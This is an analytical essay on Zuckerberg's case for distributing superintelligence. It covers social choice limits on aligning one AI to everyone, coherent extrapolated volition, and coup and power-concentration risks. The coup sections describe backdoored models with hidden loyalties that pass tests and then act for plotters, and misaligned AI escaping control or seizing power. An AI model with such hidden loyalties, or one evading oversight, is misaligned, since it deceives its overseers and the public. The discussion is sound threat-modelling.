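Zuckerberg admits that self-improving AI poses a serious difficulty. A lab that devotes little compute to self-improvement will fall behind, but one that devotes a lot may create the dominant system he fears. He proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough compute to stay in this race and still leave the "significant majority" for people's own goals. Heath calls this more a proposal to outbuild the race than a plan to stop it.

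### What he proposes

Some of the proposals are things Meta would do itself, and others are requests to governments and competitors:

- **Access:** Zuckerberg says the compute auction, which would run alongside the free version, would keep prices as low as possible and direct compute to whatever people collectively find most valuable. In practice that means whatever they will pay for, so somebody's expensive hobby could outbid somebody else's medical question.
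- **Privacy:** Personal agents would have a fully private mode, in which neither Meta nor any other provider could see a user's information or hand it over. He compares it to the encryption on WhatsApp.
- **Early copies for the government:** Labs would share checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and send engineers to help find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the finished model comes out.
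- **Board approval:** Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He urges other labs to do something similar.
- **Open weights:** Meta would resume releasing some models openly, and governments should not restrict open models, including foreign ones. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta planned to include Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.
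- **Distillation:** Developers should be free to train one model on the outputs of another, on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe.

The checkpoint proposal would let officials start work while a model is still training, so they may not need to delay its release. The Trump administration was setting up a voluntary 30-day review of new models, and Zuckerberg told the Wall Street Journal that 30 or 60 days is a long time in such a fast-moving field, Quartz reports. Early access is a good idea if the unfinished model is similar enough to the final one, though dangerous abilities might appear only late in training. It also gives the state a head start. Zuckerberg accepts that the government may need "some period of advantage" with advanced systems, which is reasonable for fixing power grids but fits poorly with his fear of tyranny.

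The private mode also conflicts with his request that labs help the police identify people who try to misuse their systems. If Meta can't see what someone asks a private agent to do, it can't report that person. Perhaps the agent could refuse dangerous requests on its own, but its safety limits would then have to work without anyone watching.

Nolan reports that Meta made its small Muse Glimmer models by distillation, using its own larger Muse Spark as the teacher. The dispute is about learning from a competitor's model without permission. Zuckerberg's defense of distillation fits his theory, because distillation lets rivals catch up with a lab that never publishes its weights. Heath says Zuckerberg added this defense late in the writing.

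The proposal for boards comes closest to limiting Zuckerberg's own power. He writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. But Heath notes that Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him choose Meta's board.

Other labs soon endorsed something similar. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls on September 29. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the pledge is voluntary and also includes board-level scrutiny. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about what became the pledge at a state dinner the week before. Yank-Jacobs credits Zuckerberg with writing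 the pledge and calls it toothless.

### The case at its strongest

The best version of Zuckerberg's argument starts from the fact that a model too dangerous for the public still belongs to a lab, whose staff can use it along with any agencies and partners they approve. The more capable the model is, the greater their advantage over everyone else, so restricting the most dangerous systems gives the most power to the people with access. Those people may be careful and decent, but nobody can count on that, which is why constitutions divide power. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the insiders were making a mistake, since they would have nothing comparable to test the model with. This argument does not require everyone to have equally good AI, or a proof that one system could never serve everybody.

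The people left off the access list would include many who need protection, such as a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. An attacker might steal the restricted model or get a similar one from another country, and these people would have to defend themselves with weaker tools. Wide access would help them defend themselves and let millions of users find faults that a small group had missed. It would certainly lead to some misuse. Zuckerberg's side only has to show that people could recover from those harms more easily than from a small group holding power that nobody could challenge.

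Read this way, Zuckerberg is not defending unlimited access, since he allows restrictions when they are truly required. He also wants defenders to stay ahead and would change his position on biology if the evidence changed. He wants whoever proposes a restriction to show that it is necessary, whereas Amodei wants developers of sufficiently capable models to test them for safety first. They disagree largely about who has to prove what, and whether the proof must come before any harm occurs.

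## Can one superintelligence be good for everyone?

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg concludes that because people's values conflict, any single superintelligence would be "incapable of being benevolent to everyone." This claim has at least three possible meanings, and some make much better arguments than others.

He might mean that no system can satisfy every preference. That is true of a superintelligence, but also of a parliament, a market or a billion personal agents. A superintelligence could resolve some conflicts, for example by soundproofing the wall between a drummer and a neighbor who wants to sleep. But no system could make two people each the sole owner of the same beach house.

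He might mean that no fair rule exists for combining conflicting preferences into one decision. That is a question for social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Even what the majority wants can be unclear. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) distinguishes this deeper problem from the obvious fact that every vote leaves an unhappy minority.

Or he might mean that a single superintelligence could never be acceptable to everyone, however well it treated them. His argument depends on this claim, because a system can sometimes disappoint people and still be good for them.

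### A majority that goes in circles

A hypothetical town with three residents has to choose a policy for an epidemic: close schools and shops for a month, require masks for a year, or have no rules. The nurse is cautious. The shopkeeper would lose his business in a closure but doesn't mind masks. The singer can't work in a mask, so she wants no rules or, failing that, a closure, which might end the epidemic.

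| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | Closure | Masks | No rules |
| Shopkeeper | Masks | No rules | Closure |
| Singer | No rules | Closure | Masks |

If they vote on two policies at a time, closure beats masks because the nurse and the singer prefer it. Masks beat no rules with votes from the nurse and the shopkeeper. Yet having no rules beats closure, because the shopkeeper and the singer prefer it. Whichever policy the town picks, two of its three residents would prefer the same alternative.

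The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Each of the three residents has sensible preferences, but the town as a whole has no consistent ranking. An AI instructed to do what the majority wants couldn't settle on an option, because a majority would prefer something else to each one. It could also cheat by choosing the order of the votes, which would let it get any of the three results even if every resident voted honestly. If it holds the vote between closure and masks first and then puts the winner up against no rules, the town ends up with no rules. If it starts with masks against no rules and then puts the winner up against closure, the town ends up with a closure.

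### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He considered any procedure that takes people's rankings of some options and produces a single ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that he thought such a procedure should meet:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
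- Social ordering: the result runs from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never goes in a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Whether the town puts masks above closure can't depend on what anyone thinks of having no rules.
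- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Arrow proved that if there are at least two people and three options, no procedure meets all five.

Arrow's theorem applies equally whether one machine combines people's rankings or a billion machines do it together, so it doesn't favor Zuckerberg's position. It applies to parliaments too. Some political theorists have concluded from it that the "will of the people" is an illusion, while others think Arrow's conditions are too demanding.

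Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) say in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the usual lesson is to relax the independence condition. This allows many workable rules, but they can give different results. In their example, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

Each of the three options wins under a different respectable voting rule. A Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C first because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majorities form a circle, and a method called ranked pairs ignores the narrowest, A over B, so B wins.

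So whoever builds a single superintelligence has to choose a rule, and the choice will favor some people over others. That supports Zuckerberg's argument about ranking values, but it doesn't show that every choice would be unfair, just as having several voting systems to choose from doesn't make every election unfair.

Arrow's procedures also ignore how strongly people feel. If a closure would bankrupt the shopkeeper while the other two hardly care, most of us would want the town to consider that. Arrow saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggests that this restriction may not apply to AI systems. A superintelligence might measure people's feelings much better than an election can, but someone would still have to decide how much the shopkeeper's despair should count against the nurse's fear.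 The same paper warns that some ethical problems may have no satisfactory tradeoff, even if we know everything about what people want. Its main example is from population ethics, where several principles that each look reasonable can together rank possible worlds in a circle.

### The voting rule inside today's models

AI companies already combine conflicting preferences, although they don't usually describe it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices by scoring each answer, then train the AI to give answers that score highly.

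Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule this amounts to. If developers had unlimited comparisons and could give every answer its own score, the usual method would rank answers exactly as a Borda count does:

Borda score of an answer = the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival answer

This rule favors answers that almost everyone finds tolerable over answers that some people love and others hate. That may be what we want from an AI that has to serve everybody, though critics have long complained that the rule rewards blandness.

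A worse problem is that near-copies of an option can change the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example using a different rule, where the option with the most first places wins. A group prefers a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one by 52 percent to 48. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are counted as separate options, its supporters split 26 to 26 and the Indian restaurant wins. Borda counts are also vulnerable to copies, and language models produce enormous numbers of paraphrases. An AI's learned preferences may therefore depend partly on how many wordings of an answer happened to appear in training.

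According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), developers could design training to preserve disagreement and represent minorities, but the pressure to sell one consistent product pushes them toward averaging out the disagreement.

### One model with many answers

Researchers on pluralistic alignment want AI systems to reflect the variety of human values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a single model could do this. Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. The model could set out all the reasonable answers. It could answer from a particular point of view on request, such as a Buddhist's or a cattle farmer's. Or it could give different answers at different times, in the same proportions as people in some population would.

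So a single system can express more than one point of view. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, which points of view the model may adopt, or which population it should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate question for developers, since a model can represent a whole country well and a group within it badly. Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence that standard alignment training may make models worse at matching the spread of views in a population.

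These methods suit conversation better than action. A chatbot can give the town three opinions about closing the school, but the town can only close it or keep it open.

### Benevolence without agreement

The claim that no single system could be acceptable to everyone is literally true, but the same is true of every alternative. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early attempt to say what a superintelligence should do, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Meta's plan would not satisfy Dennis or people who don't want anyone to build superintelligence. A more sensible test is whether a system could be acceptable to people who are willing to live on terms that others could accept too.

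Those people don't have to agree with every decision. A father with two children and one window seat will disappoint one of them without loving that child any less. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, point out that people accept a judge's ruling against them if they think the process is valid. They argue that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together, rather than shared values. They would like AI researchers to spend less time asking how to align AI with human values and more time asking "How can we live together?" But people also obey rules out of fear, self-interest or habit, as the paper notes, so peace under a superintelligence would not prove that anyone had accepted it.

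A single system would be more acceptable if it had less to do. It could prevent war and murder and otherwise leave people free, much as a constitution does. Bostrom's internally diverse singleton would work like this. Yudkowsky hoped for a "small set of universal background rules", few enough for people to learn, instead of a machine that managed every detail of their lives. Zuckerberg is right that even these rules would put some values ahead of others, but people with different values, such as a Catholic and an atheist, can live happily under the same law against murder.

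Leibo and colleagues doubt that any such rules are neutral, because they think attempts to write down universal principles always bring in the assumptions of a particular culture. A rule against harming children sounds universal until parents refuse a blood transfusion for their son on religious grounds. They argue that even preventing human extinction becomes controversial once someone has to say which sacrifices are acceptable and which parts of human life must survive.

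Yet they also rely on common rules. They want communities to shape the AI systems they use, with authority spread over many overlapping bodies, but they suggest that the company supplying the underlying model would maintain basic safety guardrails. Zuckerberg also allows for legal and safety boundaries. Nearly everyone in this debate wants some minimum rules that apply to all. Such rules are never quite neutral, but that objection applies to nearly every proposal, not just to a single superintelligence.

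### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky also had a more ambitious idea, meant to save programmers from choosing the values at all. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would think about the diamond, and not just hand over box A.

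The word "coherent" matters for Zuckerberg's argument because the AI would act only where people's considered wishes agreed. This differs from a majority vote, since a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. The AI would need more agreement to steer the world toward a particular future than to rule one out. If it found people's wishes too chaotic to predict, it would stop and call a programmer, or shut down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, gives the example that the AI should stop a machine from killing people, because nearly everyone would want that, but should not choose their pizza toppings, because they would not all want the same ones.

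A system like this would have to take sides much less often than Zuckerberg assumes. In the town, all three residents want the epidemic to end, and a superintelligence might invent a cure. But suppose it couldn't, and the residents still disagreed after thinking the matter over as carefully as possible. Doing nothing would then favor the singer over the nurse, because it would leave the town with no rules, which is the singer's first choice and the nurse's last.

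Leibo and colleagues give Yudkowsky's proposal as an example of the assumption that ideal reasoners would all end up with the same ethics. That is only partly fair, because he planned for wishes that don't converge and thought it unlikely that there was one grand theory of what everyone should care about. Their better objection is that the proposal gives imaginary, improved versions of people authority over the real ones. A devout woman, for example, might learn that a wiser version of herself had lost her faith. Yudkowsky thought people were too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good, so they should stop once a friend has heard their argument and still disagrees, but he was prepared to let his AI go further.

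The programmers would also keep a good deal of influence, because they would have to define what counts as wiser and how to weigh one wish against another. Yudkowsky admitted that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He hoped the AI would use humanity's wishes to correct mistakes in the original definition, and even to replace the whole scheme if people would want that.

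Some mistakes might be too big to correct. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky discusses a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of combining people's wishes. Under this method, representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random one becomes dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people want to put everyone else through hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Then a 1 percent chance of hell outweighs a 99 percent chance of heaven, and the other 99 percent would give up almost anything to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the method. He also wrote that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to build the system.

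The flaw is in one version of the proposal, so it doesn't prove that a single superintelligence can't be good for everyone. But a seemingly harmless detail of a bargaining rule could have given the cruelest 1 percent of people control of the future, and nobody noticed for years. Even Arbital calls the proposal much too difficult for anyone's first attempt at superintelligence. The difficulty of getting the design right is a more convincing reason for caution than the fact that people have different values.

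### Do personal agents escape the problem?

Zuckerberg proposes instead that each agent should share its own user's goals. This works very well for a lot of decisions. Conitzer and colleagues note that a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up, so everyone gets the dinner they want. But they add that splitting up wouldn't work for a system the US government used to make decisions for all its citizens, since adopting two systems would be like splitting the country in two.

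An epidemic is more like the second case, because the virus goes wherever people do. If the nurse, the shopkeeper and the singer each had a perfectly loyal superintelligent agent, their preferences would still be the same, so the agents' votes would form the same circle.

The agents might do better by bargaining. The shopkeeper's agent could accept a closure if the other two made up his lost sales, and agents could work out such a deal in seconds. But the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the default is no rules, the singer can wait, but if it is a closure, the shopkeeper has to pay the others to avoid it. With a billion agents, someone would always hold out for a better offer, so the group would also need a way to bind people who had never agreed. Without one, the agents with the most compute would probably get their way.

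Leaving people to run their private lives doesn't remove every conflict either. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a prude and a libertine with one copy of a racy novel. The prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each controls his own reading, the libertine reads the book, even though both would have preferred the prude to read it. As *AI Alignment and Social Choice* explains, Sen proved that no rule can always respect both individual liberty and unanimous preferences. The two might agree that the prude will read the book, but then he would have to give up the right to stop partway through.

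In 2004, Yudkowsky considered giving each person their own wish. He objected that someone must first decide how the wishes interact and who counts as an individual, with infants as the hardest case. He also thought the choice would be hard to reverse, because separate individuals might have no way to change the rules between them, while a collective system could still decide to let everyone go their own way.

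Zuckerberg doesn't really deny that shared rules are necessary. He accepts some limits on freedom, so presumably an elected government would decide whether to close the schools, and everyone's agents would have to comply. That is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the government rather than the agents. Trivedi and colleagues observe that developers can update AI systems in days, while legislation takes months or years. A billion agents might get around a mask rule long before anyone could amend it. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that people will resist or evade an arrangement they no longer see as legitimate, and agents that faithfully served those people would presumably help them do so.

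The nurse may lose whether one superintelligence or an elected council writes the rule. Under the council, she can campaign to change the rule or vote against its members. A single superintelligence could allow her the same rights, but she would have to rely on it, or on whoever controlled it, to keep honoring them. Leibo and colleagues see a similar danger. They expect people and AIs to go on wanting different things, and they worry most that one of them might become strong enough to ignore the rest.

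## Could a small group use concentrated AI to seize power?

So far nobody has been strong enough to ignore everyone else for long, because even a dictator needs people to carry out orders. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But officers in the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

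A ruler has to keep enough soldiers, police, officials and workers on his side, which limits what he can ask of them. The limit isn't absolute, since soldiers often obey and plenty of coups have succeeded, but it would disappear if AI could do all of these people's jobs. This is the most serious argument for distributing AI that doesn't come from Meta. It doesn't depend on whether one system can serve everybody's values, and the danger it describes is most worrying when the AI does exactly what its owner wants.

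### AI-enabled coups

"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is largely about which of a coup's usual requirements AI would remove. Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. Filan's interview with him, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), begins with how people stage coups without AI.

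The simplest danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person. Suppose a president gradually replaces infantry with drones and ministry staff with AI agents. Each replacement seems sensible because the machines are cheaper and keep soldiers from dying. The drones and agents all follow the chain of command, which has the president at the top. By the time the president orders the drones to surround the legislature, few soldiers or officials are left who could refuse.

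AI systems could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers with access to training, might build a model that behaves normally in every test but helps them at a critical moment. The paper's example is military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. The plotters might not need many robots, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces didn't intervene. Once AI systems design their own successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, with fewer human engineers to notice it.

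The third danger is that the people running an AI project could keep its best model for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and persuade people. They wouldn't need soldiers at first. Rulers have always had clever advisers, but this group could run a huge number of AI advisers at once, all working on the same plan and none likely to reveal it to a journalist.

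How a group would use these advantages depends on what power it already has. An elected leader could weaken the courts, the press and the legislature one at a time, using AI to do work that officials might have refused. A military commander with loyal robots might take the capital in a day. A company would find it harder because it has no army. It would have to plant hidden loyalties in the government's systems or get rich enough to build its own forces. Building forces would be easier to stop, because factories full of drones are hard to hide, provided that someone with the power to intervene is watching.

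Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse of their systems, check those systems for hidden loyalties, and share the best systems with several independent parties so that no small group has sole access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's robots then joined a coup, the others' might be able to resist.

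Using several suppliers would help against a plot inside one company, but not against a president whom all the robots obey. Stopping the president would require robots that refuse unlawful orders and that the president can't get retrained. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's idea of alignment, because an AI that fully shares its user's goals is a good assistant for most people but a dangerous one to give a would-be dictator. Zuckerberg does allow for legal boundaries, but a leader who is taking over the state may also be changing the laws that set them.

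The argument assumes that armies will hand a lot of force over to machines, which they have not done yet, and that the plotters will be able to make their AI obey. Scott Alexander didn't fear Dr. Evil because he doubted the second assumption, but this is less reassuring now that models mostly follow instructions. Plotters who had replaced all their human helpers would also have nobody left to monitor the AI, so a misaligned system could help them win and then take power itself.

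### The intelligence curse

A small group might also gain this kind of power without planning to. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Rentier states are governments that live on income from a natural resource instead of taxes. A government that relies on taxes needs its people to be productive, which gives it a reason to provide schools, roads and courts, and gives the people bargaining power. A government that lives on oil depends less on its people, because it mainly needs an oil field, some engineers and some guards. Ordinary citizens tend to fare worse in such countries than in countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

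Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to give powerful institutions the same incentives. Companies would make their money from AI instead of from employees' work, and governments could tax those companies instead of wages. In an earlier essay, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago quotes Laine's summary that such AI "reduces the incentives for society to care about humans" and further entrenches existing powers. In their account, this could happen without anyone breaking a law or wanting to be a dictator.

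Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly. Retired people are another encouraging example, because they do no paid work and politicians still compete for their votes. But both groups live in societies where people staff the institutions that protect them, such as Norway's army and tax office. If AI did all those jobs, the right to vote would have much less protection.

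The change could also begin well before most jobs disappear. By 1900, nitrate and iodine provided half of the Chilean government's revenue, although they made up only 14 percent of the economy. A government that got half its money from three AI companies might start listening to them more than to voters.

It is hard to say how likely a small group is to seize power this way. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk (unlikely but very bad) that human-level AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Carvalho also thinks AI might create great abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

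Drago and Laine's main remedy is to give ordinary people AI that makes them more productive instead of replacing them. They also want stronger democratic institutions and technical defenses against catastrophe. This is close to what Zuckerberg wants, but it depends on people remaining useful. Giving everyone an agent wouldn't be enough if employers could use the agents without the people.

### How a small lead could become a large one

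Either danger would be less serious if rivals always stayed close behind the leader. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that rivals might not keep up. Once AI does the research that improves AI, growth could accelerate, and a lead of a few months would become more and more valuable.

Suppose two projects double their capabilities every year and one is three months ahead. The leader will always be about 19 percent better. Now suppose the first doubling takes a year but each later one takes half as long as the one before. After three doublings, the leader is twice as good as its rival. Less than three months later, after six doublings, it is nearly nine times as good, even though the rival is still only three months behind.

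The leader would need this speed-up to last only long enough to take power, though it could not continue forever and a rival might steal or copy the leader's methods. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. This would be an unelected singleton in Bostrom's sense.

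### One project or several?

Some plans for governing AI would put all the leading developers in the United States and its allies into one project, which seems strange if the danger is that a few people will control the best AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several and tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse, because it would concentrate too much power. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note and warns against being very confident that a single project would be better.

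A single project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and no rival with the expertise and motive to expose what it was doing wrong. With no competitor to take its customers, it would have less reason to sell its best AI, so everyone outside would have weaker tools. It would probably also be closer to the government. Several companies can keep some distance from the White House because the president's attention is divided among them, but a single project would get much more of it.

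All of this makes a coup easier. The project's leaders could keep the most advanced systems to themselves without losing business, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect a hidden loyalty. The law could require the project to license its models to competing companies, or ban it from lobbying. But Forethought points out that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and asks what would stop a project with so much power from ignoring them.

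The people who favor one project also have a good case. Spies would have fewer targets, and the government could give the project its best protection. Overseers would have one organization to inspect instead of five. The western companies would stop racing each other, which could leave more time for safety work. A single project might also lower the chance of losing control of an AI. If each project has a 5 percent chance of building an AI that escapes control, the chance that at least one of five independent projects will do so is about 23 percent. The real figure might be lower, since projects that use similar methods tend to succeed or fail together, but it could be higher if competition makes each of them careless.

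Forethought thinks these benefits are smaller than they look. One enormous project would be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might start earlier, and a bigger staff gives spies more people to approach. The government could instead provide strong security for several projects, or require it. Regulation could also reduce the worst effects of racing, and competition has some benefits, such as rivals looking for faults in each other's systems. Forethought admits that its staff are not security experts and that good regulation is hard to write for such a new field.

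Combining American AI projects into one could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling compute might lengthen it, and a country that is well ahead has time to slow down when its AI becomes dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models, and a single American project might be slow and bureaucratic. Even with a long lead, politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to explain why it should stop for six months.

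Much of the disagreement is about which catastrophe is more likely. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who thought it was 50 percent could accept nearly everything Forethought says about coups and still prefer one careful project. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each option matters more than the number of projects. Its *The International AGI Project Series*, published in January 2026, explores a single project run by several governments, which would keep the AI in one place but divide control over it.

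Even if several laboratories build advanced AI, they could all keep their best models private, and the public would have to hope they never cooperated. Forethought expects competition to push them to sell better AI to more people, which seems likely as long as they gain more from selling it than from keeping it to themselves.

### Amodei's version of the fear

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is at least as worried as Zuckerberg about AI and tyranny, but draws a different conclusion. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he asks readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million inhabitants, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his view that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away.

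Amodei notes that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. He fears four uses of AI that could remove those limits: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance that can make sense of everyone's communications, personalized propaganda, and strategic advice better than any human could give. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are strong in AI, then other autocracies, and then AI companies.

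The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it curious that AI companies come last on Amodei's list. Amodei runs one, which may make it harder for him to be frank about them. Thezvi also argues that the United States is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Amodei starts with China, though, because it is an autocracy with a large surveillance system and a serious AI industry. He thinks the Chinese people would be the most likely victims.

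Amodei argues for chip controls because other defenses might not protect a country whose AI is much worse than its attacker's. The country could counter drones with its own drones and hacking with better cyberdefense, but only if its AI was about as good as the attacker's. Nuclear weapons might not deter an attacker that could find submarines or disable early-warning satellites, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never provide a clear moment to retaliate. Because AI helps build better AI, whoever gets ahead might stay ahead, so Amodei wants to keep an autocracy from getting there first. Chips are the most important bottleneck, and he thinks China is several years behind in making advanced ones in large numbers, so withholding them should work during the years that matter most.

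Wide release would do little to stop a government from using AI to repress its own people. The Chinese government could download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else, then run it in its own data centers and decide which models its citizens may use. Amodei also fears a world like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where several great powers have strong AI and none can defeat the others, but each represses its own people. That world would be multipolar and stable, but horrible to live in. Zuckerberg's argument works only if there is a balance of power between citizens and their own governments as well as between countries.

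Amodei's strategy has the opposite weakness, since it relies on the United States and its allies not to abuse the large advantage it gives them. The Decoder suggests that Amodei's products could strengthen autocracy in the United States, noting that Anthropic's model Claude runs on classified American networks through partners such as Palantir, whose products help the immigration service track down migrants.

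Amodei has since proposed several limits. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and make their use elsewhere answerable to courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving judges an "off switch." He would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk to get around privacy law. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should, in his view, have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This is very close to Zuckerberg's proposal for a superintelligent lawyer, although Amodei would guarantee it only in disputes with the government.

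### Would personal agents stop a coup?

Suppose everyone already had a capable personal agent when someone attempted one of these routes to power.

The agents would be most useful against a president with an obedient drone army before the drones were deployed. They could read every defense contract and draft law, explain to people what was happening, and help them organize protests or go to court. That might be enough to stop a leader who still had to win elections. Once they were facing drones on the streets, people would get very little help from an agent on a phone, and a judge who could switch off the drones would be far more useful. The agent couldn't refuse an order the way the Alpha officers did, and the president might shut down the network.

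Independent developers and auditors would be a much better defense against hidden loyalties than more users. Experts would probably need access to a model's weights and training records to find a hidden loyalty, and people don't get that access by using a company's app. Open weights would let outside researchers examine the version the company published, but the army might be using a different one. And if the plotters worked for the company that made everyone's agents, those agents could have the same hidden loyalty.

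If a company tried to build its own army, personal agents could help journalists and neighbors notice the factories, but the state would still have to shut them down. A foreign army would be even harder to stop. Citizens with agents might keep their power stations running through a cyberattack, but they could hardly fight off another country's military AI alone.

Wide access does the most good against a group that wants to keep the best AI for itself. If the public can use a new model soon after the lab finishes it, the lab's leaders have only a short time to exploit it, and other people can use it to work out what they are doing. Zuckerberg is right to worry about labs that keep powerful models in-house. But the lab would still have far more compute than anyone else. It could devote a tenth of that compute to one secret plan, while its billion customers split the rest among unrelated tasks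 such as homework and vacation planning.

A lab planning a coup would also be the least likely to release its best model voluntarily. Forethought suggests requiring a developer that gets too far ahead to offer the public cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. To enforce these rules, someone outside the lab would need to know what its best model was and have the power to make the lab comply.

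## Who holds the power when everyone uses a company's AI?

A law requiring every lab to sell its best AI to the public would make secret plots harder, but the labs would still run the machines that everyone depended on. This worries people who wanted decentralized AI long before Mark Zuckerberg did. They mostly agree with him that concentrated power is dangerous, but they think his plan would leave much of it with Meta.

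Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for widely distributed AI for decades, replied on the day the essay came out. His main objection, as summarized by Shimabukuro (2026), is that a balance of power among the users of a system is different from a balance of power over the system. If every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure and under Meta's licenses, people have what Goertzel calls "home ownership in a company town," because they get access while Meta keeps the power.

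In a company town, the mining company might own the shop, the water supply and the only road out. A miner who owned his house could paint it any color he liked, and he might be on equal terms with his neighbors, but none of them could do much if the company shut off the water.

Zuckerberg's thought experiments about lawyers, hackers and businesses pit people against others who have the same tools, and leave out the company that supplies the tools. If a shopkeeper wanted to sue Meta for closing her account, and her superintelligent lawyer ran on Meta's servers, she would be at a disadvantage against Meta even if she and her neighbors were evenly matched.

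Goertzel also thinks Zuckerberg's "everyone" has exceptions, because Zuckerberg supports export controls and would give American defense and intelligence agencies privileged access. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Path to Robust deAGI* describes Goertzel's alternative, a network of computers that communities own and coordinate through digital tokens, so that no company or state can take control of it. But if tokens carry influence, a few rich people could buy most of it. Goertzel has a stake in the argument too, since he is chief executive of SingularityNET, which is part of this effort.

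### What Meta promises and what users could check

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* points out that having an agent from a giant platform is not the same as having personal control over AI. How much the difference matters depends on which powers the supplier keeps and whether anyone can see how it uses them.

Whoever trains the model shapes its abilities and habits. Zuckerberg trusts billions of users to find out whether their agents share their goals. A user would notice if her agent booked the wrong flight, but she couldn't inspect its training or find out how it would behave in a situation she had never put it in. So a billion people could be satisfied with an agent that had the kind of hidden loyalty Tom Davidson and his co-authors worry about.

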